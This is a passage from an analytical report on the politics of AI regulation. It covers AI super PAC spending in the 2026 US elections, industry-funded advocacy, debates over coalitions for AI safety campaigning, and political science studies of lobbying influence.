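| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Sataua, from White's tracker |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs, as of 6 November | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | Groups promoting AI, direct spending on candidates, late October | Rouhandeh |

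The two middle figures differ mostly because each tracker has its own list of committees. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its staff use filings and news reports to choose super PACs with known ties to the AI industry, so a group with a vaguer purpose may be on one list and not the other. Estimates for single races differ for the same reason. Estimates of what AI groups spent on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

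Of Gage's total, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Leading the Future started with far more money, but its opponents spent more on candidates.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups also spent money on the race, and total outside spending passed $40 million, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

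The network that spent $8.1 million to punish Bores got the result it wanted, but that does not show that its money beat him, since the AI money on his side was nearly twice as much. Lasher, who won, was not an ally of Leading the Future and, like Bores, supported AI regulation. He had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

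Leading the Future may have cared more about influencing other legislators than about this seat. It copied its method from Fairshake, a crypto network that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on punishing critics and rewarding friends. A legislator who expects an $8 million attack for sponsoring an AI bill may decide not to sponsor it, and the network then gets its way without spending anything. Public First's money works against this deterrent, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". But other legislators could see that Bores lost even with $15 million of help. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

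### The general election

After June, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Spending on safe seats makes a network look more successful than it is. White shows this with Fairshake, whose spokesman boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a likely or clear favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Spending on safe seats can still buy goodwill with future members of Congress, but winning them is not evidence that voters agree with the donors. Leading the Future also spent on safe races from the start. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*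 noted that the group spent more than $1.2 million on two candidates who won their primaries outright, in races that were never close. By October it was giving $200,000 of support to Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

The table leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats and lists the other general-election results that Gage attributes to each network.

| Network | Candidates | Result |
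|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | For Republicans Graham, Flint and Buckhout | All lost |
| Leading the Future | For Democrat Moskowitz | Won |
| Public First | For Democrats Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener | All won |
| Public First | For Republicans De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer and Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Against Republicans Husted, Flint, Feely and Buckhout, and Democrat Gomez | All five lost |
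| Tomorrow Together | Against Republicans Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan | All six lost |

It is debatable which races each group contested. Gage says Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) counts only one, in South Carolina. Jared Moskowitz won his Florida seat by five points, so including him would make the record one win in four. White (2026) notes in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the $509,000 Leading the Future spent on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina went to her primary, which she won. Public First's $960,000 for Rhett Marques in Alabama was also primary spending.

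Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Democrats took both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats. The table includes twelve races in which Leading the Future or Public First backed a candidate, including Moskowitz's, where they backed opposite sides. Democrats won eleven of the twelve, and in the other, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, beat an independent. A candidate's party predicted the result whichever network backed them, so Public First's record is strong among its Democrats and poor among its Republicans. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's AI safety bills, won in San Francisco, where a Democrat would have won in any year.

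Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most striking record of defeating the candidates they targeted, which Gage gives as "11 for 11". That count includes Jon Husted of Ohio twice, so it covers ten people, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine had an even chance of losing, the chance of all nine losing would have been about 1 in 500. But if the Democratic wave alone gave each a 90% chance of losing, the chance would have been about 39%, and higher still once we account for a national swing affecting every race at once. Both groups also chose their targets, and they had good reason to avoid candidates who were sure to win. Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat, is the only target whose defeat the wave cannot explain, but a single race is weak evidence that the spending worked.

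Both networks plan to continue. Leading the Future told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", which credits its own spending with more than the results support.

### How much voters cared about AI

Perhaps the issue mattered even if the money did not. Before the vote, safety groups insisted that AI would move voters, while industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for a Democratic win. Each side can quote a poll:

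- In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.
- In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*
- In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

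These polls are compatible because they asked different questions. A voter can call several issues major factors while naming only one as the most important, so someone worried about electricity bills might count data centres as a major factor and still give the cost of living as the top issue. The 56% is also less impressive because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, more people in the same poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. Their organisation co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm and would have gained from claiming a larger effect, which makes this conclusion somewhat more credible.

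South Carolina is the strongest case for an AI effect. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's spending against her. Andrews won by 4.4 points. If 1% of voters had switched from Graham to Andrews because of AI, they would have added two points to her margin, and she would still have won without them. AI could have decided the race only if it changed a larger share of votes there than Cygnal's national figure suggests. That is possible, given how much the campaign talked about AI, but much less likely in most of the other seats that changed hands.

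Democratic campaigns evidently thought the subject helped them. Semafor, quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*, reported that candidates in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against tech companies or data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped the party win. Hashim, who also wants strong AI laws, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local contests.

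The local contests are the clearest evidence of public feeling because they had no party labels. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, approving 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejecting 13 proposals that would have helped construction. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But these votes were about electricity bills, water and the landscape, not whether developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer can also build elsewhere if a town bans data centres.

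Cygnal's other finding is more encouraging for safety advocates. When it asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. This looks like the broad, mild approval that Olson's theory predicts from a large group. Such approval makes it politically safe for legislators to vote for regulation, but it is too mild to endanger those who vote against it.

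### What Anthropic's money buys

A company with a large enough stake will pay for safety advocacy whether or not others do, which avoids the free-rider problem. Safety advocates used the money to hire organisers, buy advertising and give legislators some assurance of help if Leading the Future targeted them. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less after November, and thinks a federal law stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass early in 2027, though Trump could veto it.

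Critics suspect that Anthropic is buying rules that suit it. Anthropic (2026) anticipated this in its February announcement, writing that the policies were not for its benefit because good governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying that the transparency rules it wanted would cover only companies with the most powerful models.

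The list of policies in its two announcements gives a partial test, because some of them would cost Anthropic something and some would not:

- It wants developers to test dangerous models, submit them to independent evaluation and face civil penalties. It would bear these costs itself, though less heavily than a rival that tests little now.
- It wants governments to have a way to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. This could cost it a great deal.
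- It wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, and action against foreign companies that copy American models. These would mainly hurt its Chinese competitors.
- It opposes preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A company that only wanted cheap uniform rules would not ask for this.

The charge that Anthropic wants regulation only as a barrier to rivals is hard to sustain, because a power to block releases is far more than OpenAI or Andreessen Horowitz was asking for. A weaker version of the charge still holds, because neither announcement includes a proposal to limit the development of more capable models or to ban superintelligence. The proposed blocking power concerns deployment, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. An advocate who wants to halt development would be relying on a donor whose business depends on it. Public First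 does not have to follow Anthropic's list, and the people who run Public First may sincerely agree with that list. But the organisation gets up to two-fifths of its money from Anthropic, which gives it a reason not to campaign for a measure that would close the company down.

Dependence on Anthropic also makes the movement vulnerable to changes at the company. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, reporting $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. Its $40 million in gifts was about a quarter of 1% of that. The sum is trivial for the company but very large for the advocates, so Anthropic could stop giving with almost no effect on its business. Shareholders might prefer a different political strategy, or none. A similar shift has already happened quickly with Leading the Future, although in that case the pressure came from staff who wanted more regulation.

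The reputational damage may grow. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, was speaking of AI leaders in general when he described the industry's message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don’t really", and said companies would work with both parties to get that result. Voters who have heard that AI companies are buying elections are unlikely to make an exception for the one that wants safety tests, and some of the groups telling them this also want stricter AI rules. Carson and Stewart respond to suspicion by pointing to their other donors and their work with both parties. Carson said that raising $20 million in ten days in June showed that support for safeguards was winning. Their response would be more convincing if they published the names of those other donors.

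### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Anthropic funded an organisation that others ran, but OpenAI went further in California by negotiating the text of a proposed law with an advocacy group. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents and lobbies for children's safety online, proposed a ballot measure on children and AI in October 2025, after Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. OpenAI filed a rival measure that December. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI committed $10 million to it.

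Each had good reason to settle. Common Sense Media would otherwise have had to campaign for its own measure and against OpenAI's with much less money, and confused voters might have rejected both. OpenAI avoided a campaign against parents. The joint measure called for age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits, so Common Sense Media could fairly say it had won real protections.

Other child-safety advocates objected to what the compromise left out, especially strong rights for families to sue. They also feared that it would block stronger protections later, because California legislators cannot change a law passed by voters unless the law itself allows it or voters approve the change. A weak measure could have limited what the state did next, much as federal preemption would, but with a respected children's group recommending it.

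The partners later put the ballot campaign on hold and turned to the legislature. That removed the risk of locking in the text, but a company that can afford another ballot campaign still has strong leverage in legislative negotiations. Common Sense Media's approval was very valuable to OpenAI because the group had been a critic and parents trusted it. Once the group had agreed to a text, advocates who wanted more had to argue against an ally as well as OpenAI.

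## Broad or narrow: the dispute over joint campaigns on AI

Safety groups that would rather not depend on AI companies' money need allies that have members. Many people are already angry about AI, but mostly because of jobs, electricity bills, their children or the power of a few billionaires. Safety advocates disagree about whether to campaign with them. Who should join and how much to ask for are separate points of dispute, because a campaign can welcome almost anyone and still make a single demand.

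### Jobs, children and corporate power

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination", meaning they should work with anxious parents and with towns that are fighting data centres. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, thinks Congress is bound to legislate on AI, and that the groups that are organised when it does will shape the law. He expects Congress to leave out safety advocates' concerns if they have no voters behind them.

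Some evidence supports campaigning on AI's everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers hope such campaigns will create political demand for rules that also reduce the larger dangers.

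Deogin (2023) argues in *We are fighting a shared battle* that people with these different worries have the same opponent. Whether AI is a crude imitator that businesses trust too much or is close to superintelligence, a few unaccountable companies decide how to build it and everyone else bears the risk. Both camps should therefore want to slow the research, reduce the hype and let the public decide whether to develop advanced AI at all. Deogin adds that, for at least a decade, much smaller coalitions have held back solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

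But harms with the same source can need different remedies. If the government took over OpenAI and elected officials supervised it closely, the company would no longer have unaccountable power, but its next model might be just as hard to control. Deogin's argument is strongest when the proposed remedy is to slow the research, which would serve both camps.

### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a larger test in March 2026. It recruited 3,467 British adults for a randomised trial and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Participants spent time reading about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. These are four of the scores on the resulting index:

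| Harm | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded some action as well as intentions.

A score of 100 on the index almost certainly does not mean that everyone who read about the environment acted, nor does a score of 14 mean that one-seventh as many acted after reading about extinction. The middle of the ranking may also be unreliable. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal for similar experiments, proposed eight conditions. If this trial also had eight, each group would have had about 430 people. With around a quarter of them signing, two groups would need to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

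Extinction was the weakest message both in the trial and in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues. The results differ on the strongest message, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs did especially well. The issues that frighten people may also differ from those that get them to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports a Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

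For safety advocates, the larger gap is that signing a petition for "AI regulation" does not show which regulation the signer would insist on. Suppose a campaign about data-centre pollution really did recruit seven times as many active people as one about extinction. Legislators then write a bill that limits pollution and requires tests of dangerous models, and the industry offers to accept the bill if they drop the tests. If everyone in the extinction campaign objects, the pollution campaign will produce more objections only if more than one in seven of its recruits object too. The trial did not measure how many would, which matters more to the choice of strategy than the scores do.

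Supporters of broad campaigns expect some recruits to develop wider concerns. A parent who learns that companies cannot make a chatbot reliably safe for a teenager may start to wonder what else they cannot control. The history of Britain's Online Safety Act gives this view some support. A coroner partly blamed online content for the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl, and her case helped build support for the act, which gave a regulator broad powers over platforms. Britain has since extended those rules to AI chatbots. But the law still deals with what reaches users, and requiring companies to test models they use only internally would be a much bigger step.

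### A single demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Keep the Coalition Large*, responds to people who think a simple anti-AI message would be more effective. It argues that taking sides on AI art or robotic weapons would shrink the coalition against superintelligence, because someone who likes AI art or supports military drones can still want humanity to survive. Supporters may work on those issues, but the page asks them to keep that work separate from their opposition to superintelligence.

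A joint campaign can lose supporters with each demand it adds. If 70% of people support each of five demands, and their opinions on the five are unrelated, only about 17% support all of them. The loss would usually be smaller, because real opinions tend to overlap more and people often sign statements they partly dislike.

The site's example is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as terrible threats but set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow because neither wanted a nuclear war. Those governments could carry out what they agreed, but a citizens' coalition has to persuade a government first. The British trial suggests that few people will put much effort into a campaign about extinction alone.

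A union might also ask what it would get in return. Unions do not always require a concession, since two large ones backed California's SB 1047, which had no jobs clause. But endorsing a bill takes much less effort than sustaining a campaign for one.

### One word, several aims

Some people in AI safety worry about what they call conflationary alliances, whose members use the same word to mean different things. A parent might call a chatbot safe if it never encourages self-harm, while a teacher might call it safe if it does not replace her. A safety researcher might mean that the system will not escape human control. All three can march for "safe AI". A law on chatbots and children would then satisfy the parent but do almost nothing for the researcher, and the legislators who passed it might think they had dealt with AI safety.

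A related objection is that a general backlash won't produce the specific policies needed. One critic of joint campaigns cites negotiating a pause in frontier development with China and barring private individuals from owning more than eight of the specialised chips used for AI. People angry about their water bills are unlikely to propose either. The critic thinks politicians would accept such drastic measures only if they understood why superintelligence might be uncontrollable, and so would spend the time explaining that. Barnett's case against data restrictions was similar, since he also thought allies' policies would restrict the wrong things.

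Supporters can reply that the public only has to make politicians act, and that experts can draft the law. But the industry's experts will want to help draft it too, and safety advocates would need enough influence at that stage to protect the clauses they care about.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a populist movement would drop existential risk while trying to address everyone's concerns. He told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. The Center for AI Safety has already faced this kind of problem. It parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people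 would reasonably want to shut AI down.

### The objection from the left

Some of the people safety advocates hope to recruit do not want to hear about extinction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that talk of existential risk is often disconnected from people's material lives. It wants campaigns to focus on the industry's power and on harms people can see, such as data centres near their homes and software that sets their wages or the prices they pay. Deogin also blames corporate power, but would use the fear of extinction to build opposition to it.

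Other critics think warnings about superintelligence help the companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. In Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, the journalist Brian Merchant says Senator Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". If the warnings do attract investors, that is a drawback of making them, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

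The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. One issue could still crowd out another in a parliament, because legislators have limited time. In Britain, though, the dispute over copyright probably delayed AI safety legislation, which is the opposite of what these critics fear.

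### The New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, put together an unusually broad alliance. It invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The meeting took place from 26 to 28 January 2026, according to its own page, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* also places it in that month. A summary titled *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* misdates it to January 2024, and *Strange bedfellows* (2026) misdates it to January 2025.

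The page lists participants from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, a labour institute, churches and several AI safety groups. They included Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, which gathered signatures against the first site-blocking bill in 2010. His entry describes the group's view that everyone worried about AI is on the same side, whatever their reason. The organisers invited nobody from the industry. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that one organiser had seen companies come to dominate such events.

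The institute published the resulting declaration on 4 March. It contains 33 principles, including labels for AI-generated content, limits on chatbots that exploit children's emotions, and no legal personhood for AI. One principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They include Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union.

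Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved of even the least popular item. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody had to give anything up and the companies that would bear the costs were absent. The declaration also does not rank its principles, so a signatory can campaign for two of them and ignore the other 31. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American labour movement, said it supported the "spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection.

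A single demand has drawn much the same political range as a long list, at least among well-known individuals. The Future of Life Institute also organised a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Bannon, Rice, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the businessman Richard Branson signed that too. The longer declaration may have done more to bring in organisations such as unions, whose leaders have to show members that a campaign deals with their work. Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, hoped that unions and religious groups together would make lawmakers nervous in a way that her union could not alone.

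So far the alliance has been better at gaining supporters than at securing limits on frontier AI. Five days after publishing the declaration, the institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it, according to the news page carrying *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The partnership would produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which may help families but would not restrict what developers build.

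A later alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations, and one of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, leads the Future of Life Institute. The coalition's five areas of work include coordinating policy and designing better AI systems, but not a ban on superintelligence. Individual members may still campaign for a ban. Leicht worried that a broad movement would neglect this kind of demand.

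Members also present the declaration in terms that suit their own audiences. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition from a progressive campaign group, opens with billionaires "racing to see who can conquer AI first". That framing probably appeals more to Ekō's supporters than to Heritage's. A loose alliance can tolerate such differences, but they become a problem when someone has to write a bill.

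In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. About 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, only four points below the share who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the wording, and agreeing with a statement commits respondents to nothing. Still, the small gap contrasts sharply with extinction's low score in the British trial. The simplest explanation is that few of the many people who would approve of a ban would work for one.

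### The London march

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, marched in London on 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group that concentrates on the harms AI already causes. The marchers went from OpenAI's office past those of Meta and Google.

PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who took part and wrote *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, estimated about 300, with a likely range of 200 to 500. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account, mentions "thousands", but no other estimate supports that.

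A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people, so working together may have helped. But a narrower event grew by a similar amount. About 200 people protested in San Francisco on 21 March, compared with about 25 at earlier American protests, Understanding AI reports. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, chose a request he thought AI company staff could accept, a pause if every other company paused too, rather than trying to attract the largest possible crowd. Rising interest in AI could explain much of the growth in both cities.

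Some marchers in London disliked sharing a platform. Hazelden found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and thought they amounted to generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. One speaker, who had won a legal case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI. By contrast, sayyesdono complained in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* that the speakers hyped AI, and called talk of doom "the worst possible popular front". These posts show that a joint event can annoy supporters on both sides, though two blog posts cannot establish what 300 people thought.

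The partners' demands could also conflict. On its event page, PauseAI asked the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause if everyone else paused. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said so before the march. In a joint statement afterwards, published by MLex in *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), the partners asked the government for a global pause on frontier research and for citizens' assemblies whose decisions it would have to carry out. A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who study a question and make recommendations. If a binding assembly voted against a pause, PauseAI would have helped create the body that rejected its main demand.

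Fights over data centres attract far more people. In September 2025 hundreds came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, and more than a hundred spoke against a proposed data centre. The developer later withdrew. Most speakers mentioned water, but data centres use little of it compared with farms or factories. If a safety group repeated the complaint to win allies, it would risk its reputation for accuracy, but correcting the complaint would annoy the people it wanted to recruit.

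### Sanders and the risk groups

Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to bring these causes together in Congress. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. He also appeared in a widely viewed video about superhuman AI with the risk campaigner Jeffrey Ladish, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On 25 March he told reporters that AI would affect jobs, democracy, privacy and "even our very survival as human beings", which few politicians of his prominence had mentioned alongside jobs.

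That day Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation". The bill would immediately give local campaigners what they want. Everyone else in the coalition would get bargaining power, because companies that needed new data centres would want Congress to pass a law soon. But those companies would want the weakest law that could end the ban. If rules on electricity prices and children's chatbots were enough to end it, safety advocates would lose their bargaining power without getting any tests of dangerous models. Companies could also build more abroad in the meantime, as OpenAI already plans to do in the United Arab Emirates.

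With Republicans controlling Congress and the White House, one forecaster joked that the bill had a "less than zero" chance of passing. Even if a friendlier Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said the proposal addressed a "real concern" but did not say he would vote for it.

Sanders and the risk groups have also backed rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, faced Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Politicians who agree about AI can still want different people in Congress, because members vote on other issues too.

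In June, both Sanders and Trump proposed giving the American public ownership stakes in AI companies. Public stakes would address the complaint that a few billionaires keep the profits from AI, and they could appeal to voters in both parties. They might also make AI harder to slow down, because a government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models.

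## When established industries win: the cases compared

Both sides in the dispute over joint campaigns argue partly from examples, such as solar geoengineering and the Cold War hotline, but anyone can find an example that suits their argument. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by sampling large numbers of bills, rules and coalitions. Their results are a useful check on the apparent lessons of nine famous technology fights.

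### How much money helps

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew organisations at random from American lobbying records, giving those that lobbied more a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to what social workers earn for treating patients in nursing homes. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one "side", whether or not those people worked together, and followed each issue for about four years. They measured a side's success by whether it got all, some or none of what it wanted.

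Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and it still had not changed on 58 of them after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large.

The richer side won about half the time. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of 64 issues, and the side that gave more to election campaigns got its way on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the figure would be 80%, or at least 60%. Their data rule out 80% but not 60%, because with only 64 issues, chance could move the result by twelve points in either direction.

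Money looks more useful when the comparison accounts for other factors, such as whether the administration took a side. For sides trying to change a policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of funding relative to opponents raised the estimated chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the advantage had disappeared. For sides defending a policy, the same difference in funding raised the estimated two-year chance of success from 76% to 94%.

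Fights between sides with very unequal resources were rare. The defenders of existing policy had far more resources in seven cases, and policy changed in only one of them. The challengers had far more in twelve, and policy changed in five. In the other cases the sides were closer, partly because a rich campaign tends to provoke a rich opposition and rich companies recruit poorer allies. For example, telephone companies that wanted to abolish a 3% tax on calls paid for the whole campaign and brought in consumer and Mexican-American groups to "put a human face on this", but still failed.

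None of this shows that politics is fair to begin with. An industry that won a tax break decades ago and still has it appears in such data only if someone challenges the tax break, and then only as a defender of existing policy.

The executive branch's position mattered more than money. Defenders of a policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only 29% if it was. Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it opposed unions, though other groups may also have been involved. Against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, it won nine of sixteen. There are few cases, but Baumgartner and colleagues take them as a sign that citizen groups have become better than unions at checking business lobbying.

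Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, asked whose wishes predict policy. According to The Journalist's Resource, their 2014 study used the positions of voters and interest groups on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002. A group succeeded if the government did what it wanted, either by adopting a proposed change or by leaving policy as it was. They concluded that affluent Americans and business groups had substantial influence of their own, while average citizens had little or none.

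The main criticism is that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the issues, and that the rich got their way on 53% of those. So average citizens often got the policies they wanted, and few cases in the data could show whose opinion influenced policy. The data also cover only issues that pollsters thought worth asking about, which leaves out the obscure details of policy where Culpepper expects business to do best.

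### Business in Brussels

Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that business did worse than citizen groups. They studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 lobbying organisations. Commission officials placed each organisation's preferred policy on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the "reversion point", which is what would have happened without a new law. An organisation's score is then

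(distance from its preferred policy to the reversion point) − (distance from its preferred policy to the outcome).

In a dispute over noise from car tyres, manufacturers wanted no tightening of the limits (0) and environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). Without a law the result would have been 0, and the actual outcome was about 75. The environmental groups therefore scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

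By this measure, 39% of business organisations gained and 44% lost, while 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost. Business did better when there was little conflict and when the European Parliament could only give an opinion.

More than a third of the business organisations wanted exactly what would have happened without a law, so the best score they could get was zero. Dür and colleagues got much the same result after leaving such cases out. A larger problem is that the data start only after the Commission has made a proposal, so a company that won completely by persuading officials not to propose anything is missing from them. An organisation may also get what it wanted without having caused it. The later book by Dür and colleagues, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, makes the more modest claim that business has no more influence than other interests.

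The two sets of results are more compatible than they first appear. Most attempts to change policy in Washington fail, which helps whoever prefers the current rules. The Commission, by contrast, tries to propose only what it expects to pass. Of 125 proposals it introduced in 2008, 108 had completed the process when Dür and colleagues wrote, and eight had lapsed or been withdrawn. Citizen groups tend to want the new regulation that the Commission proposes, while companies tend to prefer the current rules.

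### Whether mixed coalitions do better

Researchers disagree about when it helps to have unusual allies, partly because they define success differently. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied whether 122 coalitions on 50 issues in five European countries got the policies they wanted. Coalitions that mixed different kinds of interests did better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little. Junk's explanation is that politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure makes awkward partners cooperate.

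LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* describes political scientist Geoff Lorenz's study of more than 4,700 bills. He counted a bill as successful if a committee took it up for amendment or sent it on. Bills with supporters from many industries and causes did better, especially when different parties controlled parts of the government. Large coalitions did no better than small ones, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference. But a bill that succeeds in committee can still fail to become law, as the Senate's site-blocking bill, PIPA, did after clearing committee comfortably.

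Federal agencies also write rules, and they have to read public comments first. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, compared the wording of joint comments with the final text of nearly 350 rules, assuming that an agency persuaded by a comment will often copy its language. Agencies favoured coalitions of different kinds of organisation, for example a company like Sony working with a civil liberties group. Coalitions dominated by business had no such advantage, and neither did coalitions that united left and right.

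Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence when salience was low, which seems to conflict with Junk's result. The two may both be right, because agency officials do not face voters, and a well-argued joint letter may be one of the few useful comments they receive on an obscure rule.

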